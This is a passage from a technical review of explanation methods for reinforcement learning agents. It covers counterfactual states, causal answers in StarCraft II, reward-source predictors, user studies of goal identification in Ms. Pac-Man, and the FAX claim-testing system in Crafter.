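| The agent is two squares below the dragon | 4 | 4 | −4 | 1 |

The state without the tree has the most similar features but takes the most moves to reach. A method that compares features would produce the explanation "had the tree not been there, the agent would have shot", while RACCER would produce "had the agent been standing below the dragon, it would have shot".

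The tree is surely the better answer for someone who asks why the agent didn't shoot. Reachability comes from a different use of counterfactuals, advising people how to get another result. An applicant refused a loan wants to know the easiest way to qualify, and a change she can't make is useless to her. But the cause of a refusal can be something nobody can change. A state that RACCER finds also comes after the one it explains, so the explanation describes what the agent would do later.

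Reachable states have a clear advantage because the game's rules produce them. In chess, a method that looked only for similar positions often broke the rules by adding, removing or replacing pieces. On Gajcin and Dusparic's 5 × 5 version of the dragon game, RACCER failed to produce the desired action in 21% of attempts, compared with 33% and 45% for two methods based on similarity. RACCER optimises this measure, though, so the result is less impressive than it sounds. Its states also differed from the originals in more ways, since much else changes over several moves. They averaged 3.24 on the measure of changed features, against about 2 for the other methods.

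Gajcin and Dusparic tested the explanations on 46 people, who predicted the agent's next actions, saw a state in which it would have shot, and predicted again. They report that RACCER helped people understand and predict the agent better than a similarity-based method did. Both predictions were about the same state, so the test does not show whether people could predict the agent's actions in other states.

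### Looking back, and moving bicycles

Gajcin's (2025) doctoral thesis, *Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, adds counterfactuals that look backwards. RACCER-Rewind returns to an earlier state and searches for different past actions that would have led to another decision now. RACCER-Advance looks ahead, as the original RACCER does, but searches faster. Both versions also replace cost with fidelity, meaning how likely the agent's own policy is to follow the path. This makes the altered state more typical of the agent, but not necessarily better at isolating a cause.

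The thesis also covers semifactuals, which are changes that leave the outcome the same. An example for the delivery robot is "even if the rain had stopped, the robot would still have charged". A user study found that Gajcin's semifactuals had no significant effect on people's understanding compared with a baseline.

In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems*, Gajcin, Rosero and Dusparic (2026) compare these methods on a simulated bike-sharing system. The agent moves up to ten bikes at a time between five stations, and 38 features describe the state. They adapt GANterfactual-RL to work with lists of numbers instead of images and explain 100 decisions with each method.

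| Method | Time per explanation | Plausible states | Share of features changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GANterfactual-RL | under 0.001 s | 82% | 69% |
| RACCER, original search | 191 s | 100% | 31% |
| RACCER-Advance | 35 s | 100% | 57% |
| RACCER-Rewind | 71 s | 100% | 59% |

GANterfactual-RL needed around 16 hours of training beforehand. A state counts as "plausible" if it satisfies only three rules, including that no station holds more bikes than it has room for. RACCER's states satisfy these rules automatically because they come from the simulator. Any different action counted as a success, presumably even sending six bikes instead of seven. Gajcin and colleagues did not test whether the explanations help people.

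The last column is the most discouraging, because even the method with the fewest changes altered about 12 of the 38 features. An operator who reads that changing 12 features would have changed the agent's action doesn't know which of them to look at.

### Finding the change that mattered

If the agent acts differently in an altered state, the changes together were enough to change its action, but some of them may have been irrelevant. For example, "had the battery been full and the weather dry, the robot would have delivered" is a valid counterfactual, although the full battery alone would have been enough. Finding out which change was responsible requires undoing them one at a time.

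Requiring realistic states makes this harder in the town where the battery is low exactly when it rains. A generator trained on the town's records would tend to change the battery and the weather together, because it has learned that full batteries go with dry weather. It would therefore tend to avoid the states that separate the two explanations, such as a full battery in the rain. A tester who creates these states anyway faces Atrey and colleagues' objection to blurred screens, that the network's reaction may be arbitrary.

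Undoing changes one at a time can also miss the effects of combinations. Testing every combination of two changes takes only four runs of the agent, but with 12 changes a single explanation would take 4,096. In *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function*, Naderi, Akherati and Chen (2026) test all four combinations of two changes in Crafter, a survival game similar to a two-dimensional Minecraft, where a player needs an iron pickaxe to mine a diamond. They add or remove a diamond and an iron pickaxe in recorded states and read the network's forecast of future reward for each combination. The forecast was highest with both present in 95.6% of the tested states, compared with the 25% expected if the order were random.

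Naderi and colleagues conclude that the network has learned when a diamond can be collected. The ordering alone doesn't prove this, because a network that simply added a fixed bonus for each object would produce it too. If the network has learned the rule, a pickaxe should be worth more when there is a diamond to mine:

V(both) − V(diamond only) > V(pickaxe only) − V(neither)

Another of their experiments makes that likely. Giving the agent the fuller inventory of a later stage usually lowered the forecast, probably because it indicates that the agent has already collected most of the rewards. A pickaxe with no diamond in view should therefore add little to the forecast or even lower it. These are still forecasts, so to explain why the agent walked towards a diamond, one would have to run its policy on the same four states and see in which of them it walks that way.

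## Causal answers to "why" and "why not" in StarCraft II

A counterfactual can also keep the state fixed and change the action, as the "what if" questions in the extended version of CAPS do. *Explainability Framework for Policy-Aware Autonomous Agents* (2026) gives the example of a vehicle that drove down road A. If another route would have taken longer, one can conclude that the vehicle took road A to save time, but only by assuming that travel time played a part in the choice. A vehicle that takes road A every day, whatever the traffic, would save just as much time without choosing the road for that reason.

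*Explainable Reinforcement Learning through a Causal Lens* (Madumal, Miller and colleagues, 2020) presents a method of this kind for StarCraft II, a strategy game in which players construct buildings, train an army and attack an opponent. The agent played a reduced version with four actions and nine variables. Its goals come from the reward, which it earns for destroying enemy units and buildings, whereas intention-aware policy graphs infer an agent's goals from its recorded behaviour.

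### From graph to sentence

The method starts with a hand-drawn graph. Its nodes are quantities in the game, and each arrow is labelled with the action through which one quantity affects another. Madumal and colleagues call the graph and its equations an action influence model.

| Action | Arrows start at | Arrows lead to |
|---|---|---|
| Build supply depot | workers | supply depots |
| Build barracks | workers | barracks |
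| Train offensive unit | supply depots, barracks | own units |
| Attack | own units and other facts about the battle | enemy units destroyed, enemy buildings destroyed |

The program then fits an equation to the agent's recorded play for each quantity and each action that changes it. With linear regression, the equation for training has the form

own units = a + b × (supply depots) + c × (barracks)

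The person supplies the arrows, and the data supply a, b and c.

To answer "why this action?", the program follows the arrows from the action to the reward. It keeps only the first quantity that the action changes, the last quantity before the reward, and the reward, because a long chain could overwhelm the reader. Answering "why not?" requires two chains. In Madumal and colleagues' example, the agent has 12 workers, 1 supply depot, 2 barracks and 22 units. It builds a supply depot, and the user asks why it didn't build barracks.

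1. The chain for the actual action runs from supply depots to own units to enemy losses.
2. The chain for the user's action runs from barracks to own units to enemy losses.
3. The program computes the conditions under which building barracks would have been the best choice. These are the same as the present ones, except that there are 3 supply depots.
4. It keeps only the difference, 1 depot against 3, and adds the goal.

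A sentence template turns this into the answer that building a supply depot was more desirable, in order to have more supply depots, because the goal is to destroy more units and buildings. The sentence omits the numbers 1 and 3, which are the most informative part. It is also unclear where the 3 comes from. By the printed definition, the program should keep what leads into the user's action at its present value and simulate what follows from it, which would change the number of barracks and units but not the number of depots.

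A larger problem is that almost nothing in this procedure depends on the agent. Given the same state and equations, it would produce the same answer for a scripted player that builds a supply depot every 30 seconds without looking at the game. The group's follow-up paper, *Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, acknowledges that the equations model the environment and not the policy, so the answers explain why an action would be a good idea, not why the agent chose it.

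The contrast could be tested by loading the same state with 3 supply depots and seeing whether the agent now builds barracks. Madumal and colleagues instead used the equations to predict the agent's next action. They computed how much each equation would change its quantity and picked the action with the largest change, assuming that a good player does whatever makes the most difference. Their predictions were right 94.7% of the time in StarCraft II, but they don't report how accurate it would be to always predict the agent's most common action.

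### Predicting the agent after reading the answers

Madumal and colleagues tested the answers on 120 people, 30 in each of four groups. The first group saw only video of the game. The second saw statements that an action was likely to increase a relevant variable. The third received the causal answers with the matching part of the graph, and the fourth received a more detailed version that broke the actions into smaller steps. After five clips in which they could ask questions, participants watched eight new clips and predicted what the agent would do next. A correct prediction earned 2 points and "I don't know" earned 1.

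| Explanation | Mean score (out of 16) | Correct predictions (out of 8) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.53 | 4.2 |
| Relevant variable | 8.97 | 4.5 |
| Causal, detailed | 10.20 | 5.1 |
| Causal | 10.90 | 5.5 |

The last column comes from a second analysis in which "I don't know" scored zero. The ordinary causal answers were significantly better than both no explanation (p = 0.006) and the relevant-variable statements (p = 0.034), a gain of about one more correct prediction in eight. The detailed version was not significantly better than either.

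People also gave the causal answers higher ratings for completeness, satisfaction and sufficient detail than the relevant-variable statements. They predicted the agent better with the causal answers but did not report significantly better understanding. Compared with no explanation, only the rating for sufficient detail was significantly higher.

Trust did not differ significantly on any of four questions, which asked whether the agent was predictable, reliable and safe and whether people had confidence in it. Madumal and colleagues suggest that people may need more interaction with an agent before they trust it, or that this agent was not a trustworthy player. If the agent was untrustworthy, an explanation that raised trust would have been misleading. A study with both a good and a bad agent could distinguish between these possibilities.

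The better predictions are evidence that the explanations are useful, but people can make them by learning how the game works and assuming that the agent plays sensibly. They would mispredict the moves where it doesn't, which are often the ones that need explaining.

### Naming the action that comes next

For the follow-up, 30 people watched StarCraft II agents and wrote 240 explanations. They often mentioned a later action that the present one made possible, for example that the agent wanted barracks so that it could train soldiers. Psychologists call this an opportunity chain, in which A enables B and B causes C. For example, water from a storm enables ice to form, and the ice causes someone to slip the next day. A distal explanation adds the future action, B, to the answer.

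The new method is also meant to take the agent's policy into account. It trains a small decision tree to imitate the agent, with only as many leaves as there are actions, and takes its reasons from the path through the tree. A separate network predicts the future action from the agent's recent states and actions. In all six tasks, the tree predicted the agent's actions better than the equations did.

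| Task | Best equations | Small tree |
|---|---|---|
| StarCraft II | 94.7% | 97.4% |
| Cartpole | 86.0% | 96.8% |
| Taxi | 74.2% | 82.4% |
| LunarLander | 72.1% | 72.8% |
| Mountain Car | 69.7% | 88.7% |
| BipedalWalker | 56.9% | 68.0% |

But the program then filters the tree's reasons through the hand-drawn graph. In one example, the tree arrives at "build supply depot" by testing whether the agent has 4 units and 1 barracks. Barracks are not on the graph's path from supply depots to the reward, so the program deletes them, and the user reads only about the 4 units and the goal. The tree imitates the agent's choices, while the graph describes the game. If the agent did respond to the number of barracks, the filter has removed a true reason because it made no sense in the game. But the number of barracks may also merely accompany the real cause. Changing that number and running the agent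 would show which explanation is right.

The finished sentences can also be overstated. In another example, the agent trains a marine (a soldier) instead of building barracks. The answer given is that the number of units is below "the optimal number 18", and that training a marine enables an attack. The paper's calculation compares 10 units with 5 and does not show where the 18 comes from. In any case, a threshold in a tree that imitates the agent marks the point where the agent's behaviour changes, and that point need not be optimal.

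The user study had 90 participants and three scenarios: the usual battle, a rescue mission and a building task shared between the agent and the participant. Everyone saw all three scenarios, each with a different type of explanation, and answered four questions per scenario.

| Scenario | No explanation | Causal | Distal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battle | 38% | 50–53% | 60% |
| Rescue | 62% | 71% | 80% |
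| Shared building task | 46% | 50% | 81% |

(The paper gives two figures for the causal answers in the battle.) Distal explanations were significantly better than no explanation in every scenario, but significantly better than causal ones only in the shared task. In that task participants chose their own next action, while in the other two scenarios they predicted the agent's. An explanation that includes the next building in the sequence comes close to telling participants what to do. That is useful for a teammate, but it makes the result weaker evidence that participants understood why the agent acted.

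Counterfactuals about actions don't always help. *ACTER* (2024) generated changes to an agent's earlier actions that would have prevented a failure. In a study with 60 people, non-experts who saw the alternative action were no better at diagnosing and correcting failures than those who saw only which past action to change. The task required reasoning over longer chains of events than the tasks in earlier studies did.

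Both StarCraft papers describe the hand-drawn graph as a weakness, since drawing one may be infeasible for larger problems. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via a Causal World Model* (Yu, Ruan and Xing, 2023) removes this requirement by learning the causal structure from data, and reports that the resulting model is accurate enough to train agents with. A learned graph still describes the environment, but there is more reason to treat it as an explanation of the agent if the agent was trained with the same model, because an error in the model could then have shaped the policy.

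### One predictor for each source of reward

A Q-value combines all future rewards in a single number, so it can't show whether an agent avoids a corridor because of the stairs there or because the goal is further away. Alabdulkarim, Singh and colleagues (2022), in *Experiential Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, recover this information by training an extra network, an influence predictor, for each source of reward c. The predictors learn from the agent's own experience during training but do not affect what it does. In their first experiment, each one learns

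U_c(s, a) = |r_c| + γ × max U_c(s′, a′), over the next actions a′

where r_c is the reward from source c alone. When a user asks "why not up?", the program simulates the agent's own route, then forces the user's action and lets the agent continue from there. It compares the average influence of each source along the two routes. The answer might be that going up passes close to the stairs and that going down feels safer.

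Forcing one action can reveal little if the agent undoes it at the next step. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes* (2023) warns that in continuous settings a single deviation is likely to be negligible or easy to reverse. Alabdulkarim and colleagues let users specify a longer sequence of actions, and *TalkToAgent* (2025) lets them hold an alternative action for a period or substitute a different policy.

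Because the formula removes the minus sign for dangers and then takes the maximum, the predictor for stairs learns how quickly an agent could fall down them if that were its goal. An agent that always walks past the stairs safely has an expected loss of zero from them, but their influence is still highest when the agent is beside them. The influence therefore measures closeness to danger, not how much danger contributes to the agent's Q-value.

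In the user study, 81 people watched an agent in MiniGrid, a simple grid world, go around a wall to reach a green square. Some coloured shapes were dangerous, but participants didn't know which. The researchers set up the first round so that everyone guessed the agent's direction wrongly, then gave each group its assigned type of explanation and counted correct guesses in the next two rounds.

| Explanation | Both guesses right |
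|---|---|
| Influence of each reward source | 86% |
| Average Q-value of each route | 67% |
| Heat map of values | 63% |
| None | 55% |

Each group had about 20 people, and only the difference between the first and last rows was statistically significant. Participants found the influence explanations easier to understand than the Q-values and heat maps, and rated the influence explanations highest on every question except trust. The influence explanations were also the only ones that named the dangerous shape. No group received a plain list of the agent's rewards, which would have identified that shape without any predictors.

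### A sum that matches

Alabdulkarim and colleagues also tested faithfulness directly. In MiniGrid, the action with the highest total of positive minus negative influences matched the agent's choice 72% of the time, and a classifier trained on the influences reached 76%. Agreement rose above 90% where the influences were strongest. In states where the goal's influence was at least 0.2, the goal predictor alone matched the agent every time, so citing danger in those states would not improve the prediction.

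The second experiment used Crafter, with 15 predictors for things like collecting wood, fighting zombies and finding a diamond. Over nine runs of one agent on one map, the predictors' combined values differed from the agent's own by an average of 3.13%. Alabdulkarim and colleagues take this as a sign that the predictors are highly similar to the policy. They report no user results for this game.

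The close match is not very surprising. In Crafter, the predictors estimate rewards along the agent's own runs, and the total reward is the sum of its parts, so well-trained predictors should add up to the agent's value whatever the agent's reasons are. The total can also be nearly right when some of the parts are badly wrong. The diamond is worth 50 points and every other achievement at most 1. Shortly before the agent gets the diamond, the forecast reward should be close to 50, and 3.13% of that is about 1.6, so the zombie predictor could be completely wrong at that point without a noticeable effect on the total.

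Even if every part were correct, the sum would not identify the part that decided the action. Take two invented situations in which an agent goes down rather than up:

| Situation | Action | From the goal | From the stairs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Up | 9 | −3 | 6 |
| 1 | Down | 8 | −1 | 7 |
| 2 | Up | 7 | −3 | 4 |
| 2 | Down | 8 | −1 | 7 |

The stairs count more heavily against going up in both situations, so an explanation that compares influences would mention them both times. Without the stairs, the totals would favour going up in the first situation (9 against 8) but still favour going down in the second. To test this in a trained agent, one can replace the stairs with ordinary floor and see which way the agent goes.

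## Whether people can tell an agent's goal from an explanation

A user study tests how well people understand an agent from its explanation, rather than testing the agent itself as replacing the stairs with floor does. It needs a question with a known right answer. The studies of CAPS graphs and of the causal answers in StarCraft II asked people to predict the agent's next action. Towers, Du and colleagues (2025), in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, instead asked people to identify the agent's goal, because agents learn to maximise reward over a whole game.

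Each agent learned from a different, known reward function, so participants' answers about its goal can be checked. A participant who names another goal is wrong, however convincing the explanation was. A satisfaction survey records only participants' impressions of an explanation, so a misleading one can still get five points out of five.

Gyevnar and Towers call a measure objective if it depends on what people can do with an explanation. They would also collect ratings, to see whether people's beliefs match their performance. *XRL-Bench* (2024) instead uses "objective" for measures that involve no people, such as fidelity, and warns that relying too much on human judgement can favour persuasive explanations.

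### Four goals in Ms. Pac-Man

In Ms. Pac-Man, the player eats dots in a maze while ghosts give chase. Eating an energy pill turns the ghosts blue for a while, and the player can then eat them too. Towers and colleagues trained one DQN agent for each of four goals:

| Goal | Reward |
|---|---|
| Eat Dots | +1 for each dot |
| Eat Energy Pills and Ghosts | +1 for each energy pill and each blue ghost |
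| Survive | +0.5 for each step alive |
| Lose a Life | −0.5 for each step alive |

They included the last goal because people who debug agents also have to recognise irrational behaviour. Participants saw a frame of the game with one of four kinds of explanation, then picked the agent's goal from the list:

- Dataset Similarity Explanation: a video of what the agent did in a similar situation in the past.
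- TRD Summarisation: a chart of the reward that the agent expects at each of the next 40 steps, with a summary in words by the language model GPT-4o.
- Optimal Action Description: a sentence that states the agent's next action.
- SARFA: a saliency map, made with Puri and colleagues' method.

Towers developed Temporal Reward Decomposition (TRD) in his thesis. It changes the agent's network to output a separate reward forecast for each coming step instead of a single Q-value. For the delivery robot, the Q-value of 9 for charging would become "0 now, 9 at the next step".

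The 100 participants, recruited through the website Prolific, each answered four questions per method, giving 400 answers for each row below. The last two columns count participants, and the bottom row shows what 100 people would achieve on average by guessing.

| Explanation | Accuracy | Right answers | At least 1 of 4 right | 3 or 4 right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video of a similar situation | 53.0% | 213 | 91 | 44 |
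| Expected rewards | 34.9% | 140 | 87 | 9 |
| Next action | 28.7% | 115 | 72 | 8 |
| Saliency map | 22.5% | 91 | 67 | 5 |
| Guessing | 25% | 100 | 68 | 5 |

(The printed percentages differ slightly from the counts.) With saliency maps, people did almost exactly as well as guessers.

### Beating a guess

A guesser's expected accuracy is

Σ P(g is the right goal) × P(the guesser says g), summed over the goals g

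When each goal is right a quarter of the time, someone guessing without an explanation will average 25%, whichever goals they prefer. Seeing the frame can't raise that average, because each of the 20 frames in the study appeared equally often with each of the four agents. Gyevnar and Towers advise researchers to include a group without explanations in every study, but here that group would have averaged 25% however well its members knew Ms. Pac-Man.

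The baseline for a single goal depends on how much people favour that answer. People who read only the next action recognised the Survive agent in 46 of 100 answers, but they also named Survive in 98 of the 300 answers about other agents. The 46% should therefore be compared with 33% rather than 25%.

The number of right guesses among n answers varies by chance, with a standard deviation of √(n × ¼ × ¾), or 8.7 for 400 answers. At the usual 5% level, a method needs at least 117 right answers to beat guessing. The videos and the expected rewards scored well above this threshold, and the next action scored just below it. The true threshold is a little higher because one person's four answers are not independent.

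Smaller effects need much larger samples to detect. An 80% chance of detection requires about 26 independent answers if people's true accuracy is 50%, about 156 if it is 35%, and about 610 if it is 30%. The next-action sentences may therefore have helped a little, but too little for the study to detect.

People are more likely to identify an agent's goal by chance when they have fewer options to choose from. In a survey for *Local Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2022), participants judged whether an agent in a simplified Pac-Man had learned to hunt the ghost or to eat the food. With two options, someone guessing at random has a 3% chance of getting five answers in a row right, compared with 0.1% with four options.

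### Confidence and self-rated understanding

Participants rated their confidence in every answer. After finishing with each method, they rated from 1 to 5 how well it had helped them understand the agent's goal. In the table, "confident" includes "very confident".

| Explanation | Confident answers | Accuracy of confident answers | Understanding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video of a similar situation | 68% | 57% | 3.56 |
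| Next action | 55% | 28% | 3.50 |
| Saliency map | 47% | 24% | 3.23 |
| Expected rewards | 45% | 37% | 3.01 |

People rated the next-action sentences almost as highly as the videos, although they were right about half as often with the sentences. They rated the expected rewards lowest, even though accuracy with these was second-highest. With the videos, confidence somewhat predicted accuracy, which rose from 31% for "unconfident" answers to 60% for "very confident" ones. Towers and colleagues report the opposite trend for the next-action sentences, but that trend depends on the two extreme confidence levels, which contain 9 and 48 answers. Accuracy at the three middle levels stayed between 28% and 30%.

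Across participants, the correlation between average confidence and accuracy was 0.16. With 100 people, that is too small to distinguish from zero, which would take a correlation of about 0.2. Towers and colleagues conclude that self-reports can't establish whether an explanation is effective, and these figures support that conclusion.

### Selected clips and saliency maps

The most successful explanation was a clip of the agent playing, but Towers and colleagues did not test whether a different clip would have worked as well. An earlier study, *Local and global explanations of agent behavior* (Huber, Weitz and colleagues, 2021), suggests that the choice of clip matters. It compared selected clips with random ones, each with and without saliency maps.

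The selection method, HIGHLIGHTS, picks the moments when the choice of action matters most. It originally measured a state's importance by the gap between its highest and lowest Q-values, as CAPS does for deterministic agents.

When the delivery robot has a parcel and a low battery, its Q-values are 9 for charging and 3 for delivering, so the importance is the difference, 6. With a full battery the values are 9 and 10, and the importance is 1. HIGHLIGHTS would therefore show the robot with the low battery. In the Atari game, an agent may have hardly tried some of its nine actions, which makes the lowest Q-value arbitrary. Huber and colleagues therefore subtracted the second-highest Q-value from the highest instead. Their version, HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, also skips moments that resemble ones already selected. Each video showed five moments, with a little of the play before and after each one.

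Layer-wise relevance propagation produced the saliency maps. It starts from the Q-value of the chosen action and works backwards through the network, dividing that value among the neurons that contributed to it.

Researchers trained three Pac-Man agents. One learned from the normal score, one earned rewards only for power pills (also called energy pills), and one lost 100 points whenever a ghost ate it. The 133 participants, split into four groups, chose up to three of six objects as the most important to each agent's strategy. They also judged which agent in each pair played better, where guessing would be right half the time.

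| Clips shown | Object score | Better player identified |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 1.50 | 54% |
| Random, with saliency | 0.73 | 65% |
| Selected | 2.50 | 70% |
| Selected, with saliency | 2.55 | 71% |

Selecting the clips helped significantly in three of the four comparisons. The exception was identifying the better player when both groups had saliency maps (p = 0.18). Satisfaction ratings matched performance in the object task, so they are not always misleading.

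The maps brought no significant improvement. They came closest when people with random clips chose the better player (p = 0.062) and when people with selected clips described the strategies in their own words (p = 0.088). Among people with random clips, those who saw the maps had half the object score of those who didn't. Huber and colleagues tested only whether the maps raised this score (p = 0.965), but a test of whether they lowered it would have given a p-value of about 0.035.

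The object scores have a weakness, because Pac-Man himself counted as a right answer for every agent. The researchers regarded his position as the agents' main source of information. Someone who picked only Pac-Man each time would have scored 3, more than any group's average, without being able to tell the agents apart. Huber and colleagues ignored this choice when scoring their later study of counterfactual frames. The 2021 study also counted how often people named the object specific to each agent's goal, and the groups with selected clips did better on this measure too.

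*Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) paired HIGHLIGHTS with a breakdown of the agent's predicted reward by source, rather than with a saliency map. Participants had to say which of two rewards an agent prioritised, or whether it was indifferent. Such a breakdown nearly states the answer, a problem that Gyevnar and Towers list as a limitation of goal prediction.

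### A wrong answer despite a faithful explanation

An explanation can be faithful even if few people can tell the agent's goal from it. The chart of expected rewards comes directly from the agent's own forecast, and an expert could learn a lot from it. Surviving brings 0.5 at every step, dots bring 1 every two or three steps, and pills and ghosts bring 1 every 20 to 30 steps. Yet participants mistook the Survive agent for the Eat Dots agent more often (42 answers) than they identified it correctly (27).

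Participants did notice the minus sign. They recognised Lose a Life, the only goal with negative rewards, in 51 of 101 answers, and wrongly named it in only 24 of the 299 answers about the other agents. Of the remaining 275 answers about those agents, 89 (32%) were right, about the same as the 33% expected from guessing among three goals. Even the minus sign depends on how the researchers wrote the reward. A reward of +1 for losing a life, with later rewards counting for less, would also teach an agent to die quickly, and its chart would contain no negative numbers.

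Some participants may not have tried hard, since those who spent more time on the questions tended to be more accurate (a correlation of 0.33) and the survey had no attention checks after the opening instructions. Others distrusted correct information. Several complained that the stated next action was impossible because a wall was in the way, although the agent had chosen that action.

Saliency maps are easy to misread. In pilot studies for the 2021 experiment, some people thought an agent was good because its map was spread over many areas, which they took to mean that it considered more information. The agent had not yet learned which information was important. Towers and colleagues found that the most common answer was wrong for all four agents in their study, so they suggest that participants consistently mistook the saliency maps for evidence of other goals. But a chi-squared test on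 their counts gives a p-value of about 0.2, so the answers may have been unrelated to the goals.

Similarly, Huber and colleagues go beyond their evidence when they take the saliency maps' failure to help people as an indication that the agents pay no direct attention to their goals. Fewer than a third of the justifications in the saliency groups mentioned the maps. If people ignored the maps, their scores are weak evidence of what the agents responded to.

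People can read a saliency map when the answer is an object on the screen, but a map can't mark a goal such as surviving, which has no location there. Greydanus and colleagues showed participants videos of the Breakout agent that relied on hint pixels. Without saliency maps, 67.7% thought the agent mainly used the ball, while with them the same percentage correctly named the hint pixels.

### A right answer for another reason

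High accuracy in naming an agent's goal doesn't show that the explanation is faithful either. A viewer who sees Ms. Pac-Man eat a pill and chase blue ghosts can work out the goal from the rules of the game. The clip doesn't show which inputs the network used, and it shows a similar decision rather than the one being explained. With these clips, participants correctly identified the goal of the Eat Energy Pills and Ghosts agent in 69% of cases. But they also chose that goal for the Eat Dots agent slightly more often than the correct one (46 answers against 41), presumably because the two agents can look alike over a short stretch of play.

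Knowledge of the game can make an explanation look better than it is. When Iyer and colleagues tested their object saliency maps in *Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks* (2018), people predicted Pac-Man's next move as well from plain screenshots as from the maps. In one test, 75% of those shown a screenshot expected him to go left, and all but one of the explanations they gave mentioned the cherry on that side.

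In an extreme case, a program could copy the goal from the training code and print "this agent wants to survive". Participants would score 100% on identifying the goal, even though the program never examined the network or the current state.

### The goal and a single action

An agent has the same goal at every step, so the goal alone can't explain why it turned left at a particular step. Towers found that agents with different goals chose the same action in nine of the 20 frames, and in five of them the goals were Eat Dots and Survive. In such a frame, the next-action sentence is identical for both agents, so a reader can't tell from it which goal the agent has. If exactly two agents agreed in each of the nine frames, even a perfect reader of the sentences could expect only 89% accuracy.

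In the other 11 frames, the goal may have affected the action, and researchers can check this without participants by using agents whose goals are known. Two agents trained on the same reward can also choose different actions because they started from different random weights. Researchers would therefore have to train several agents for each goal and see whether actions differ more between goals than within them. That would show whether training for another goal tends to change the action in a given frame, but not which ghost or dot the agent responded to.

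Another task that Gyevnar and Towers propose concerns the cause of a single action. Participants see a list of changes to the state, such as removing the nearest enemy, and pick one that they think would make the agent act differently. Researchers can check the answer by running the agent on the changed state. The task isn't suitable for counterfactual explanations, which would usually reveal the answer, but it could test a saliency map or a statement of purpose. Someone who has concluded that Ms. Pac-Man turned left to escape a ghost would choose to remove the ghost. If the agent still turns left, that conclusion is probably wrong, even if the person is right that the agent's goal is survival.

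## Testing an explanation claim by claim in Crafter

We can test a person's explanation of the Ms. Pac-Man agent's move by removing the ghost and running the agent again. The same test works when a language model wrote the explanation, and a program can run it. *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI* (Kim, Mun and colleagues, 2026) presents a version called FAX, which explains agents that play the survival game Crafter (XAI is short for explainable AI). A language model drafts an explanation of the agent's actions, splits the draft into claims, and tests the doubtful ones by editing the game state and running the agent on the edited state.

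Kim and colleagues want to prevent language models from explaining an agent's moves without evidence about the agent. A language model can use its extensive knowledge of games like Crafter to write a sensible reason for almost any move. Giving it the output of explanation tools doesn't solve the problem, because some of those tools are unreliable and the language model states their errors confidently.

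### From draft to final answer

The language model, Qwen3-32B, receives a user's question along with a description of the state, the agent's action and the relative Q-values of the best actions. FAX then takes it through five stages:

1. Planning: it decides what information it needs.
2. Tool use: it can call four tools. SHAP estimates Shapley values for the input features, HIGHLIGHTS lists the five most important moments of the episode, MACE searches for counterfactual states, and State Editing changes chosen features and returns the agent's new action.
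3. Drafting: it writes a first explanation.
4. Verification: it tests the claims in the draft, using only MACE and State Editing.
5. Final response: it rewrites the explanation in light of the tests.

Kim and colleagues call MACE and State Editing "inherently faithful" because their results come from running the agent itself. If State Editing reports that the agent goes left after an edit, the agent does go left after that edit. FAX may use SHAP and HIGHLIGHTS to suggest claims, but not to prove them.

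### Why make a stone pickaxe?

Kim and colleagues illustrate the verification stage with the claim that an agent made a stone pickaxe because it prioritised gathering iron. The claim is plausible because a player in Crafter needs a stone pickaxe to mine iron.

The language model first isolates the claim and looks at where it came from. If the only support is a SHAP value or general knowledge of the game, the claim needs a test. The model may plan up to three tests per claim, and should choose ones whose result could contradict it. Here it could remove everything related to iron from the state and run the agent again. There are three possible verdicts:

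| Result | Verdict | What FAX does with the claim |
|---|---|---|
| The agent still makes the pickaxe | refuted | removes or rewrites it |
| The agent does something else, as predicted | corroborated | may keep it |
| The edit is invalid or the result is ambiguous | inconclusive | omits it or expresses uncertainty |

Kim and colleagues don't report which verdict this claim received.

A refuted claim could still be true. The agent sees only 9 × 7 squares of the map, so it might make the pickaxe for iron that it has yet to find. Another agent might make one simply because it was rewarded for making pickaxes during training. Both would still make the pickaxe after the visible iron was removed, so FAX would refute the claim for both, though it is true of the first agent. The edit tests whether the iron in view causes the action, but the claim is about the action's purpose. Letting the agent play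 on would at least show whether it then looks for iron, but State Editing returns only the next action.

Single edits also fail when an action has two sufficient causes. For the robot with both a low battery and a recall order, FAX could test each correct reason separately and refute both. The language model is instructed to control for alternative explanations, which partly addresses this, but it still picks the edits and interprets the results. "Inherently faithful" therefore describes the agent's reaction to an edit, not the conclusion about why the agent acted. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that even a valid counterfactual doesn't prove a unique cause.

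### Three agents and ten questions

Kim and colleagues built CRAFTER-XAI-Bench to compare FAX with other systems. They trained three DQN agents with different rewards. Diamond Seeker earns extra reward for achievements related to diamonds, Item Hoarder earns extra reward for a larger inventory, and Pacifist loses reward when it attacks monsters. General knowledge of Crafter shouldn't be enough to explain all three agents, since they can take the same action in the same state for different reasons.

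The benchmark has 41 scenarios, each of which combines an agent, a state and a question. The questions are of four kinds:

- Why (10 scenarios), such as why the agent crafts a pickaxe instead of a sword.
- What if (11), such as whether it would change its plan if it knew where a diamond was.
- Counterfactual (10), such as when it will sleep.
- Plan (10), such as what it will do in the future.

This is a smaller sample than 41 suggests, because the scenarios reuse ten questions and 14 states.

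The score measures simulatability, with a language model in place of the human reader. An evaluator, also Qwen3-32B, reads the state, the question and the explanation, then writes five predictions. Each prediction consists of a claim from the explanation, an edit to the state, and the action the agent should take after the edit if the claim is true. A program makes the edits and runs the agent. The score is the share of predictions that match the agent's real actions, so the evaluator doesn't judge its own predictions.

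Kim and colleagues ran every system three times. One baseline, a dashboard, just displays the output of every tool except State Editing. Another is a language model without tools, and a third can call all the tools but follows no fixed procedure. The evaluator also rated how well each explanation was written, and the table shows these ratings on a scale from 0 to 1.

| System | Why | What if | Counterfactual | Plan | Average | Fluency |
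|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dashboard | 0.31 | 0.19 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.20 | 0.26 |
| Language model alone | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.11 | 0.17 | 0.14 | 0.99 |
| Language model with tools | 0.08 | 0.34 | 0.12 | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.99 |
| FAX without verification | 0.13 | 0.28 | 0.11 | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.99 |
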